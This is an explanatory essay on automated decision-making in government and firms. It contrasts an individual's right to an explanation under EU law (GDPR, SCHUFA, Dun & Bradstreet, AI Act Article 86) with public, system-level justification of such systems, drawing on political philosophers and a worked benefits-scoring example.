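# Individual Rights to Explanation and System-Level Legibility of Automated Governance

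## How does explaining one decision differ from understanding the whole system?

Automated governance is the use of automated systems to make or steer decisions that bind people. Most of it happens in public bodies that handle welfare, immigration, tax, policing or child protection, though some firms hold comparable power over the people they assess. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk cites a 2020 survey that found 45 per cent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine-learning tools.

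Much of the argument about openness in this field concerns individual explanation, which means telling one person, the decision subject, why their case came out as it did. Understanding the whole system means knowing what its operators want from it, how it treats people overall, how its behaviour changes and how it interacts with other systems. An individual explanation can be accurate and still add almost nothing to that wider understanding.

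### A refusal letter

A hypothetical benefits agency decides one million applications a year. A computer model scores each application from 0 to 100 for the risk that the claim is false or ineligible. The agency refuses applications that score above 70 unless a caseworker changes the result.

One refused applicant, Ana, learns from her letter that her application scored 72, above the cut-off of 70. The letter lists three things that raised her score: two changes of address in the past year, two months without payslips, and an earlier claim. It also says that one more payslip would have brought her under the cut-off.

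Real letters are often worse. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied Reddit discussions among people applying for Canadian visas. One post concerned a traveller who had C$1,500 to cover a layover of about four hours in Canada. One stated ground for the refusal was that "your assets and financial situation are insufficient". Canada uses an automated system to sort such applications, but human officers make all the refusals, so vague reasons are not unique to automated decisions.

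Ana's letter is better than that, but she still cannot tell from it how many other people the agency refused. Suppose it refused 120,000, or 12 per cent, with 9 per cent in one region and 20 per cent in another. Her letter would read the same if the regions had equal rates. She also cannot tell whether the cut-off has changed. Suppose managers lowered it from 75 to 70 in March, and refusals rose from 80,000 to 120,000 a year. Her score would have passed in February, but every statement in her April letter would still be true.

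The letter also omits who chose the model's objective, which was to look for false claims rather than, for example, eligible people who are about to give up on the form. It doesn't include the override rate, the share of automated recommendations that human reviewers change. If caseworkers reverse one refusal in a thousand, they may be approving refusals without properly checking them or supervising a very accurate model, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

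The people a system harms have the strongest motive to find its faults. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of logging tools for making computer systems more transparent, points out that these people cannot necessarily detect or show that the system is at fault, while its operators hold the error logs and can manage disclosure to their own advantage. Hicks adds that some information is useful only when there is enough of it for an aggregate view.

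### What the technical terms mean

A model here is a procedure that turns facts about an application into a prediction. Programmers may write its rules by hand, or a computer may learn them from records of past cases. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) call a learned model "glass-box" if experts can still inspect its rules and "black-box" if they cannot do so in any meaningful way.

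The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, gives families a score from 1 to 20. Auditors can read the model's weights because it uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. A score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. Allegheny's call screeners combine it with their own judgement when they decide whether to send an investigator. A cut-off is a blunter way to attach consequences, since it sets a fixed line on the scale with a different result on each side.

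Suppose the benefits agency's model is simple enough to print:

score = 40 + 8 × (address changes) + 6 × (months without payslips) + 4 × (earlier claims)

For Ana that gives 40 + 16 + 12 + 4 = 72.

A local explanation is a technical account of how a model behaves at and near one case. Here it is easy to give, because the formula shows that her moves contributed 16 points, the missing payslips 12 and the earlier claim 4. With a black-box model, analysts have to estimate the contributions, often by fitting a simple stand-in model to the complex one. Rystrøm and colleagues stress that the results are approximations, not exact causal pathways. Pamuk adds that the stand-in is not guaranteed to be close enough to the original. Analysts can also attempt a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour across all cases, but Pamuk reports that current global methods are less accurate than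 local ones.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in a case to change the outcome. Ana has several. One fewer move would have given her 64, one more payslip 66, and no earlier claim 68. All of these are correct, but she can now act only on the payslip. Somebody has to choose which to print, and Pamuk argues that this choice gives them some power over what the applicant does next.

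It is also true that Ana would have received her benefit if managers had left the cut-off at 75. Counterfactual methods do not produce this statement because they vary the facts about the applicant and hold the agency's choices fixed. This is why Pamuk objects that they place responsibility for the outcome on the individual.

Whether an explanation should include the statement about the cut-off depends on who wants the explanation. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example of a red car. It is red because of the wavelengths it reflects, because someone painted it, and because the dealer had no other colour in stock. All three are reasons, but whether each one explains the colour depends on what the questioner knows and wants to do. On their account, a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, let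 the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least roughly true. "The algorithm outputted a no" is a reason for a refused loan but usually fails as an explanation. By the same test, the payslip explains the refusal to Ana, who wants to reapply, while a member of parliament asking why refusals rose by half needs to hear about the cut-off.

### Functioning and decision, before and after

The best-known version of this distinction comes from a dispute over European data protection law. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) separate explanations of system functionality from explanations of specific decisions. An explanation of system functionality covers a system's logic, significance, envisaged consequences and general operation. An explanation of a specific decision covers the rationale and circumstances of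 one outcome, such as how the system weighted the features of that case.

They also distinguish explanations by timing. An *ex ante* explanation comes before the decision and an *ex post* explanation after it. In their credit scoring example, the provider can tell a customer before any decision which types of data the system considers, that its purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set an interest rate. After the decision, the provider can repeat all that and also tell her what her score was, which of her data counted and how much. The provider normally can't give reasons for a specific decision until it has been made. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for simple models that the provider has fully disclosed. The benefits agency's formula is such a model, and with it Ana could have worked out her 72 before she applied.

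Selbst and Powles argue in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that, in many systems, a complete explanation of the system together with a person's data already explains the decision about that person. Their reason is that machine-learning models are generally deterministic, so the same inputs to the same model give the same output, and there are no special rules for special cases.

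Understanding a whole model seems to be enough to explain any one of its decisions, but the reverse is not true. Suppose an agency scores applicants with a formula that includes a term adding 15 points for those with no fixed address. Ana has an address, so the term added nothing to her score and the letter explaining her decision does not mention it. Even a full and honest explanation of her case would not tell her about a rule that may be deciding thousands of others.

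Even the forward inference has limits. Someone who has the complete formula can compute any applicant's score but not the refusal rate, because that depends on who applies. The formula also doesn't show what caseworkers do with the scores. Selbst and Powles say the output stays the same "unless the model changes", and the experts who reviewed Canada's visa system endorsed retraining its models every three months, so a complete explanation of one of those models could be out of date by the next quarter. Selbst and Powles conceded in 2017 that systems with randomised outputs might one day prove useful. Public administrations have since started using language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that when such a model explains its own output, the explanation may not reflect the real basis of the decision.

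The same disclosure can serve both kinds of understanding. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists exposing bias and giving decision subjects a chance to challenge errors among the benefits of disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions. (A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.) If the agency published its formula, Ana could check her arithmetic and a researcher could ask why moving house counts as a sign of a false claim.

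### From the case to the system

A model is only one part of what reaches Ana. Pamuk uses the term decision system for the whole assemblage of data, algorithm, decision rule, human operators and outcomes, and separates five aspects of a decision that somebody could be asked to justify. Applied to the benefits agency, they are:

1. The individual outcome: why it was appropriate to refuse Ana.
2. The decision rule: why these weights and this cut-off are right for everyone.
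3. The objective: why the system optimises one measure and not another. A model that predicts which claims investigators will mark as suspicious picks out different people from a model that predicts which claims will lead to overpayment.
4. The training: how the developers fitted the model to that objective, and how well they succeeded.
5. The effects on society: who gains and who loses, and how the system changes relations between groups.

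In Pamuk's analysis, counterfactuals and disclosure of the model address the individual outcome and the decision rule. The objective, training and social effects of the whole system call for what Pamuk names system-level justification, a public defence by the officials responsible.

A system's individual decisions can be easy to explain even when its overall effects are hard to see. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that denies benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break. Anyone can understand the rule, and an official can explain each refusal in a sentence. But the rule may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave, which people can detect only by comparing outcomes for women and men.

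Britain had a much larger case in 2020, when the pandemic forced the cancellation of the A-level exams that decide university places. The government assigned grades with an algorithm (written by hand, not learned from data) that used each school's past results and each pupil's rank within the school. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades lowered the most. From a counterfactual explanation, such a student would have learned that a higher class rank would have led to a better grade. In Pamuk's account, the public could judge the system because officials explained that they aimed to hold down grade inflation and preserve past averages, and people could compare those aims with the pattern of who lost out.

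The ladder describes one system at one time, so it has no obvious place for drift, a change over time in how a system decides, whether or not anyone chose it. No rung covers whether officials could still alter or withdraw the system if they wanted to, which is the worry behind the phrase "structural loss of human control". Justification also requires more than knowledge, since the agency could publish refusal rates for every region without defending any of them.

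### Legible to whom?

The usual word for that kind of knowledge is legibility, but James C. Scott used it in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for the state's attempt to make society readable to itself. In his account, the premodern state knew little about its subjects' wealth, landholdings, location or even identity. Permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers helped officials tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellion. Scott compares this to the modern beehive, whose removable frames let the keeper inspect the colony and take the honey without destroying it. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), he observes that local names work well for people who know the area, whereas the state designs its naming practices to guide an official "stranger".

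When the benefits agency reduces Ana's year to moves, payslips and claims, it simplifies her life in the way Scott described. System-level legibility reverses the roles, with the public trying to understand the agency. It is the degree to which people outside a system can understand its aims, overall behaviour, changes over time and interactions with other systems. Scott's warning about simplification applies here too, because a published national refusal rate of 12 per cent would hide the region where the rate is 20 per cent.

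Legibility also depends on the reader, as the Canadian visa system illustrates. Reviewers from the country's National Research Council praised its decision-tree model for transparency, and the immigration department kept that type of model over more complex ones partly because it is easier to explain. The department also published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, though only nine of the risk questions ask for a long answer. Applicants on Reddit, meanwhile, were asking each other how large a bank balance to show and whether a US visa would speed up the process. Das and colleagues draw these questions from about 5 per cent of some 3,200 posts and do not present them as representative opinion. They also found that the assessment gives limited detail on which features the model uses or how the sorting affects outcomes. The department keeps change logs,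 tests for bias and records overrides, but according to its own assessment many of these materials are not public.

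## What is an affected person entitled to be told, and why?

If Ana lived in the European Union, she could ask the benefits agency to explain its decision rather than rely on what it chose to put in its letter. EU law gives people the right to ask for an explanation of automated decisions about them, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. Newer laws on consumer credit and artificial intelligence add other rights.

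### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally need authorisation by law. Whichever exception applies, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene.

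Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone whose data an organisation processes can ask whether it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for that person. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to supply the same information without being asked.

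This wording left unclear who had made the decision when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. It also left unclear whether "the logic involved" meant how a system works in general or why it produced one person's result. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR guaranteed only the general explanation.

### When a score counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled who makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores consumers for lenders. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay based on how others with similar characteristics behaved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade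 secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

If the Court had accepted that last point, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have given one because lenders generally don't know how the score is calculated. The Court avoided this gap by treating the score as a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for the score's effects, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that a score with such a determining role falls under Article 22.

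So whether OQ had this right depended partly on what banks did with other people's scores. Ana would face the same problem. Her agency could argue that its decisions are not solely automated because caseworkers can change a result. If they almost never do, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score is the real decision, although that case involved two separate organisations and the Court did not rule on a single agency with its own staff. Ana would need the override rate to argue this, and her letter doesn't include it.

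The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if no affected person invokes it.

### What the explanation must contain

CK, a customer in Austria, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. But the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The company also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

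An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company provided nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act. CK went back to court. The judges appointed an expert, who proposed giving her the data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

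In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU answered the Austrian judges' question about what the GDPR required. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced for them. That settles the 2017 dispute in favour of the broader reading. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how.

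Handing over the algorithm does not meet this test. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. An organisation can't escape the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Ana's letter gives this kind of counterfactual explanation in its sentence about one more payslip, so it might well pass. It would still leave out the cut-off that managers lowered in March.

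The words "actually applied" also mean that Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy the right with an accurate account of a calculation that nobody used to decide CK's case. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable result that CK received, the company has to explain the difference.

Trade secrets can limit what a person is told, but the organisation does not decide the limit. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to release. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The expert's list of scores would have to go through the same procedure if it contained other people's data. CK has a right to an explanation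 of her own result, but she would need permission from a judge or regulator to compare it with other people's.

### Rights in credit and high-risk AI

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, contains a separate right, and Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act contains another. Both can apply to decisions that are only partly automated.

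| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Anyone whose personal data feeds the decision | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses | People subject to a decision based on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision with such effects that the person believes has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights |
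| **Who must answer** | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a scoring company | The lender | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
| **What it must explain** | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and the consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
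| **What the person can do next** | Ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | Give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision | The article itself provides nothing further |

A loan like OQ's falls within the credit directive, so her lender would have to explain the assessment even if a bank employee had made the final decision. But according to the Court in SCHUFA, the lender generally lacks the details behind the score, so it would have to obtain them from the scoring company. CK's phone contract would fall outside the directive, because an ordinary contract for a continuing service paid for in instalments is not a credit agreement.

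Ana's best hope among the newer rights is Article 86 of the AI Act, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It would also entitle her to learn how much the score contributed to her caseworker's decision, which the GDPR might not. But her claim would depend on where the agency got its formula. The Act generally does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the agency's staff chose the weights by hand, Article 86 probably wouldn't apply, though the GDPR would still cover the processing of her data.

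Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It therefore matters most in cases like Ana's, where a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's duty to explain may not apply.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections set out how to classify high-risk systems, what requirements the systems must meet, and what their providers and deployers must do. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

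The lawmakers' reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by the time of the update.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, gives it no later date, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk is in Article 6, which has been postponed. The stronger reading seems to be that Article 86 can't be applied until Article 6 does, because Article 6 also exempts some of the listed systems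 when they pose no significant risk, so the list alone doesn't settle which ones count. One could still argue that the list is enough to identify them. Until a court rules on this, a refused applicant can't count on Article 86 before December 2027.

Anyone who tried to use it earlier would also face practical problems. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that a deployer builds its explanation from the instructions that the system's provider must supply under Article 13. The provider's duty is postponed. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them is also postponed, so some would not know to ask for an explanation.

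Even after the new date, a provider that put a type of system on the market before the Act's cut-off can keep supplying that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### The Uber fine

Article 22 is already in force, and in August 2026 it led to one of the largest fines ever issued under the GDPR. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts where low ratings persisted. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this, in breach of Article 13. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case and reports that the deactivations counted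 as automated decisions because no human had taken part in them (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

Uber disputes much of this and has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it has never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate to the number of people affected, since low ratings led to the deactivation of 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover.

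The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, began the case in 2020 by filing a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped drivers request data about the decisions that affected their work. A fine does not compensate the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io is now preparing a class action to seek compensation, at least four years after the last deactivation in the case.

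### Why a person should have this right

A legal right can exist without a good moral reason behind it. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations whether or not a statute requires them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a moral right to something if it is necessary to protect one of their important interests from a serious threat, and if protecting it does not cost others too much.
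2. One such interest is informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent your interests and values to the people who make decisions about you, and to pursue them within an institution.
3. This interest is especially important in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, where some people have power over others who cannot reasonably leave.
4. Opaque decisions threaten it, because people who don't know the rules can neither plan around them nor hold anyone to account for applying them badly.
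5. Protecting it requires explanations of two kinds: which rule led to the outcome, and what is supposed to justify that rule.
6. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh's argument fits Ana's position well because she can't take her claim to another benefits agency, and someone inside the agency can change her result. The argument would also require more than EU law does. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the agency would have to explain how it used her two changes of address. Vredenburgh would also require it to explain why moving house should count against anybody, which is closer to Pamuk's demand that officials defend the decision rule.

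The argument depends heavily on its fourth and fifth steps, and a critic could deny that explanations are necessary. An ombudsman or auditor with full access to the system might protect applicants better than a letter that many of them will struggle to use. This is a good reason to have auditors, but they can't entirely replace the applicant. An auditor may discover that the agency wrongly refuses 3 per cent of claims without knowing that Ana's payslips are missing because her employer went bankrupt. Ana knows why they are missing, but she may not realise that the reason matters to her claim unless somebody tells her.

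The harm done by explaining is also open to dispute. If honest applicants know that payslips lower the score, dishonest ones know it too and may forge them. This risk is a stronger objection to revealing a pattern that fraud investigators look for than to revealing that the agency wants evidence of income, which applicants could have guessed.

Another argument starts from personal autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of their own life, who needs a reasonable range of options and the ability to choose among them. Decisions about benefits, credit and work open some options and close others. Someone who doesn't know why an option has closed can't tell whether to try again, try differently or give up, and has to plan by guesswork. The Canadian visa applicants were in this position when they asked strangers on Reddit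 how large a bank balance to show.

Autonomy gives Ana a reason to want an explanation even if the refusal was correct and nobody will hear an appeal, whereas self-advocacy gives her one only if someone will listen. But the autonomy argument is hard to limit. People plan their lives around many choices that others never explain, such as rejecting a job application or ending a friendship, and few would say that the law should require reasons for all of these. The argument works best when combined with Vredenburgh's third step, since an institution that people can't avoid, and that controls something they need, has more influence over their plans than a stranger does. A selective explanation can also undermine autonomy, for instance by leading Ana to pursue a former employer when she could have challenged an error in her address history.

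### What one person can do with an explanation

Some lawyers doubt that individual rights like these are much use. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them effectively. CK's experience supports this argument. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the EU judgment, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Even then, the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

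Still, an explanation can greatly help someone whose case contains an error. Suppose one of the two moves in Ana's record belonged to another woman with the same name. Correcting the record would bring her score below the cut-off, but she can't spot the mistake unless the agency tells her that it counted two moves. The GDPR gives her a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the Court has treated access to information as necessary for using that right.

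A refusal is also much easier to appeal when it comes with reasons. The Court's main ground in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was that people can't properly contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it. If Ana knows that the missing payslips counted against her, she can send a caseworker proof that her employer closed. The caseworker can take the bankruptcy into account even though the formula has no term for it.

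Even if she has no grounds for appeal, she can use the explanation to decide what to do next, which in her case is to wait for one more payslip before applying again. This may be the most common benefit of an explanation, and it does not require a lawyer.

### When the system treats someone well

Suppose another applicant, Ben, has moved once and is missing one payslip. He scores 54, and the agency pays him. He lives in the region where the agency refuses 20 per cent of applicants, and he suspects something is wrong with the system.

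Article 86 wouldn't help Ben, because it requires a decision that he considers harmful to his own health, safety or fundamental rights. The credit directive doesn't cover benefits. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR could help, because it doesn't require a refusal. If the agency's decisions count as solely automated, Ben can ask how it reached his result, and he would learn that his move added 8 points and the missing payslip 6. He could also contest the decision, but that would put only his own payment at stake. The agency's explanation would not include the regional refusal rates or the lower cut-off, because neither is part of how it used his data to reach a score of 54.

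A regulator can go further by enforcing Article 22 without waiting for a refused applicant to complain, and the AI Act imposes separate duties to register, assess and monitor high-risk systems. But Article 22 is also about whether the agency may make a particular kind of decision about a person and what safeguards that person has. An agency with legal authority, accurate letters and a working appeals process could satisfy it and still lower its cut-off every March. Ben would have no refusal to appeal until the cut-off reached his score.

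## What is the public owed beyond reasons given to individuals?

When the benefits agency lowered its cut-off, it began refusing 40,000 more people a year. Even accurate letters to these people would not explain why the agency made the change. Several political theorists and lawyers argue that the agency owes that explanation to the public, or to a body acting for the public. They disagree about who should receive it and by what standard it should be judged.

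### Explaining a result and defending it

An explanation tells someone how a result came about, while a justification defends it as right or appropriate. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, illustrate the difference with a car crash. A driver wakes up paralysed in hospital and asks why the crash happened. The investigator's report describes the forces that loosened the front wheel and the molecules that broke when the car hit the barrier. The report may be entirely true, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car, and would think Ford was evading the question if it answered with microphysics.

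Gillis and Simons think technical accounts of models often miss the point in the same way. They imagine a Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded sex, location or reading habits and watch their News Feed change in response. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats, but he still wouldn't know why Facebook ranks posts by engagement and relevance. Gillis and Simons fear he would stop asking. They offer no evidence that explanations have this effect, and an explanation didn't stop CK, who went back to court after Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that didn't fit the refusal.

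They base their argument on a definition of accountability in which an institution must justify its conduct to someone and may face a sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. A king who governs gently for fear of revolt is not accountable, because he doesn't have to justify his conduct to his subjects. The agency's letter to Ana doesn't make the agency accountable either, because the letter gives no justification for the cut-off and Ana can't penalise the agency if the cut-off is a bad one.

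She is also poorly placed to be the main check on the system. Like Edwards and Veale, Gillis and Simons doubt that most people can use what they are told, and they cite research showing that people struggle with much simpler consumer disclosures. Nor would Ana have the other 119,999 refusals, which she would need in order to look for discrimination. Gillis and Simons therefore want institutions to justify themselves to a regulator with enough information, staff and legal power to respond. The regulator would ask:

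- what the decision procedure is for, and which policies constrain it
- how the institution defined the outcome that the model predicts
- how it chose and labelled the training data
- which facts about people it included or left out
- how staff and automated scores interact, and how this affects the overall results

The institution would have to give reasons for each answer. Gillis and Simons wrote mainly about companies, but the questions apply equally to the benefits agency.

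They find a partial basis for this in the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before they begin. According to the regulators' guidance, this duty also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so it could apply to Ana's agency even if its caseworkers' involvement defeated her claim to an explanation. But regulators are not the public, and they may not be democratic themselves. Gillis and Simons compare them to central banks, which can hold others to account despite the same shortcoming, and leave the problem for others to solve.

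### Who gains power from an explanation

Pamuk asks how different kinds of explanation change who has power, distinguishing a person's power to achieve their own aims from an institution's power over what that person does. A counterfactual explanation can increase both at once.

Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses a model to tell parents what they must do to get their child back. The advice might be to keep appointments, but it might also be to stop drinking, enter mental health treatment or move house. The parents now know how to get the result they want, but they have little choice except to obey, and they can't check whether the advice makes sense. Social workers give such advice too, but parents can argue with them and are more likely to recognise their reasons. Pamuk adds that people who follow a model's recommendations make its predictions more accurate, which makes the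 system harder to reform.

Withholding the advice wouldn't give the parents back any power, though. The agency would still have their child, and they would have to guess what it required. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual widens what people can achieve, so the argument supports demanding more than counterfactuals better than it supports withholding them.

Governments could also disclose technical details of a system: the model's structure, the data that go into it and the weight it gives to each factor. Pamuk thinks this is better than secrecy, provided that other institutions can check the experts who interpret the material. Pamuk argues that most people can't use it without such experts. Officials often can't either, so they rely on contractors, who may work for the company that built the system. These experts end up deciding what counts as bias and how much error is acceptable.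 Those are political judgements, and the public has no established way to hold the experts responsible for them. The experts can also present the results selectively.

A system-level justification would instead put the burden on the officials who buy and run the system to defend its purpose, its effects and the trade-offs they made. Pamuk's most detailed example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department policy announced in March 2025. The department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for posts that support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and cancels the visas of students whose posts fit that description. According to news reports, it cancelled 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students the evidence against them or explain how it was using the tool.

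A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn which phrases she should have left out of her posts. Other students would then avoid those phrases, but nobody would be closer to knowing whether the policy was defensible. Technical disclosure might produce a list of the phrases the tool weighs most heavily. If the list included verses from the Quran, people would suspect bias but could not tell whether the tool had taken context into account. Pamuk would ask the officials how they defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used as training examples and whether they looked for supporters of every terrorist group or only some. The officials would also have to say how many visas they were willing to cancel by mistake to avoid missing one real sympathiser.

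Officials would answer in legislative hearings, public consultations and the press, and they could lose their jobs if their answers were bad enough. Pamuk admits that none of this works without an attentive public and an effective way to punish officials. An official can also give a persuasive defence that isn't true. The public needs figures to test it against, so justification can't replace disclosure.

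*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes a rule that could connect the two. Decision-makers would disclose how often their systems make mistakes and how those mistakes are distributed, which does not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the design. If the disparity were large, they would have to disclose more unless they could show why they should not. If the benefits agency wrongly refused 2 per cent of eligible applicants in one region and 6 per cent in another, it would have to explain the gap or open more of its design to scrutiny.

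### Lazar's duty to the political community

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of legitimate power. Lazar starts from the claim that one person's power over others always needs defending, because it threatens their freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves together. A full defence covers what the power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. A wise dictator might use power well but would still have no right to it.

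Lazar argues that a government can't meet the second and third of these demands in secret. Suppose a town chooses 100 residents at random to be litter constables, tells only them and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't distinguish this constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. The general principle is a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of a community be able to work out whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately and with proper authority.

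On this view, officials owe explanations to the people they make decisions about, but primarily to the whole political community. They must be able to produce an account of any decision on request, though they don't have to send one to everyone. In many cases an account of the system will do. It should cover the rules the system applies, the evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. Lazar thinks officials can supply most of this without explaining in detail how a complex model works inside.

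Critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials and doctors generally want what their patients want, safeguards that government often lacks. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar's reply is weaker where officials can check predictions afterwards. The benefits agency could pay a random sample of high-scoring applicants and investigate how many were ineligible. Even then, the public would have to know that the agency had run the test and what it had found.

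Lazar also says that justification alone isn't enough. Much of the apparent contradiction with Gillis and Simons is about wording. By "mere justification" Lazar means a reason why a decision was permissible, with no account of how anyone reached it, and Gillis and Simons want institutions to give both. But Lazar's emphasis matters when officials have no good defence of a decision, because they still have to explain how they made it.

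### Who sets the standard

Pamuk's reply to Lazar relies on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic and agent-centred accountability. Forensic accountability means judging conduct against norms that already exist, as a court does. Agent-centred accountability is what someone owes to the person they act for, who can decide what counts as acting well on their behalf. An auditor checks a shop manager's books against accounting rules, but the shop's owner can dismiss the manager because she doesn't like how he treats customers, even if his books are perfect.

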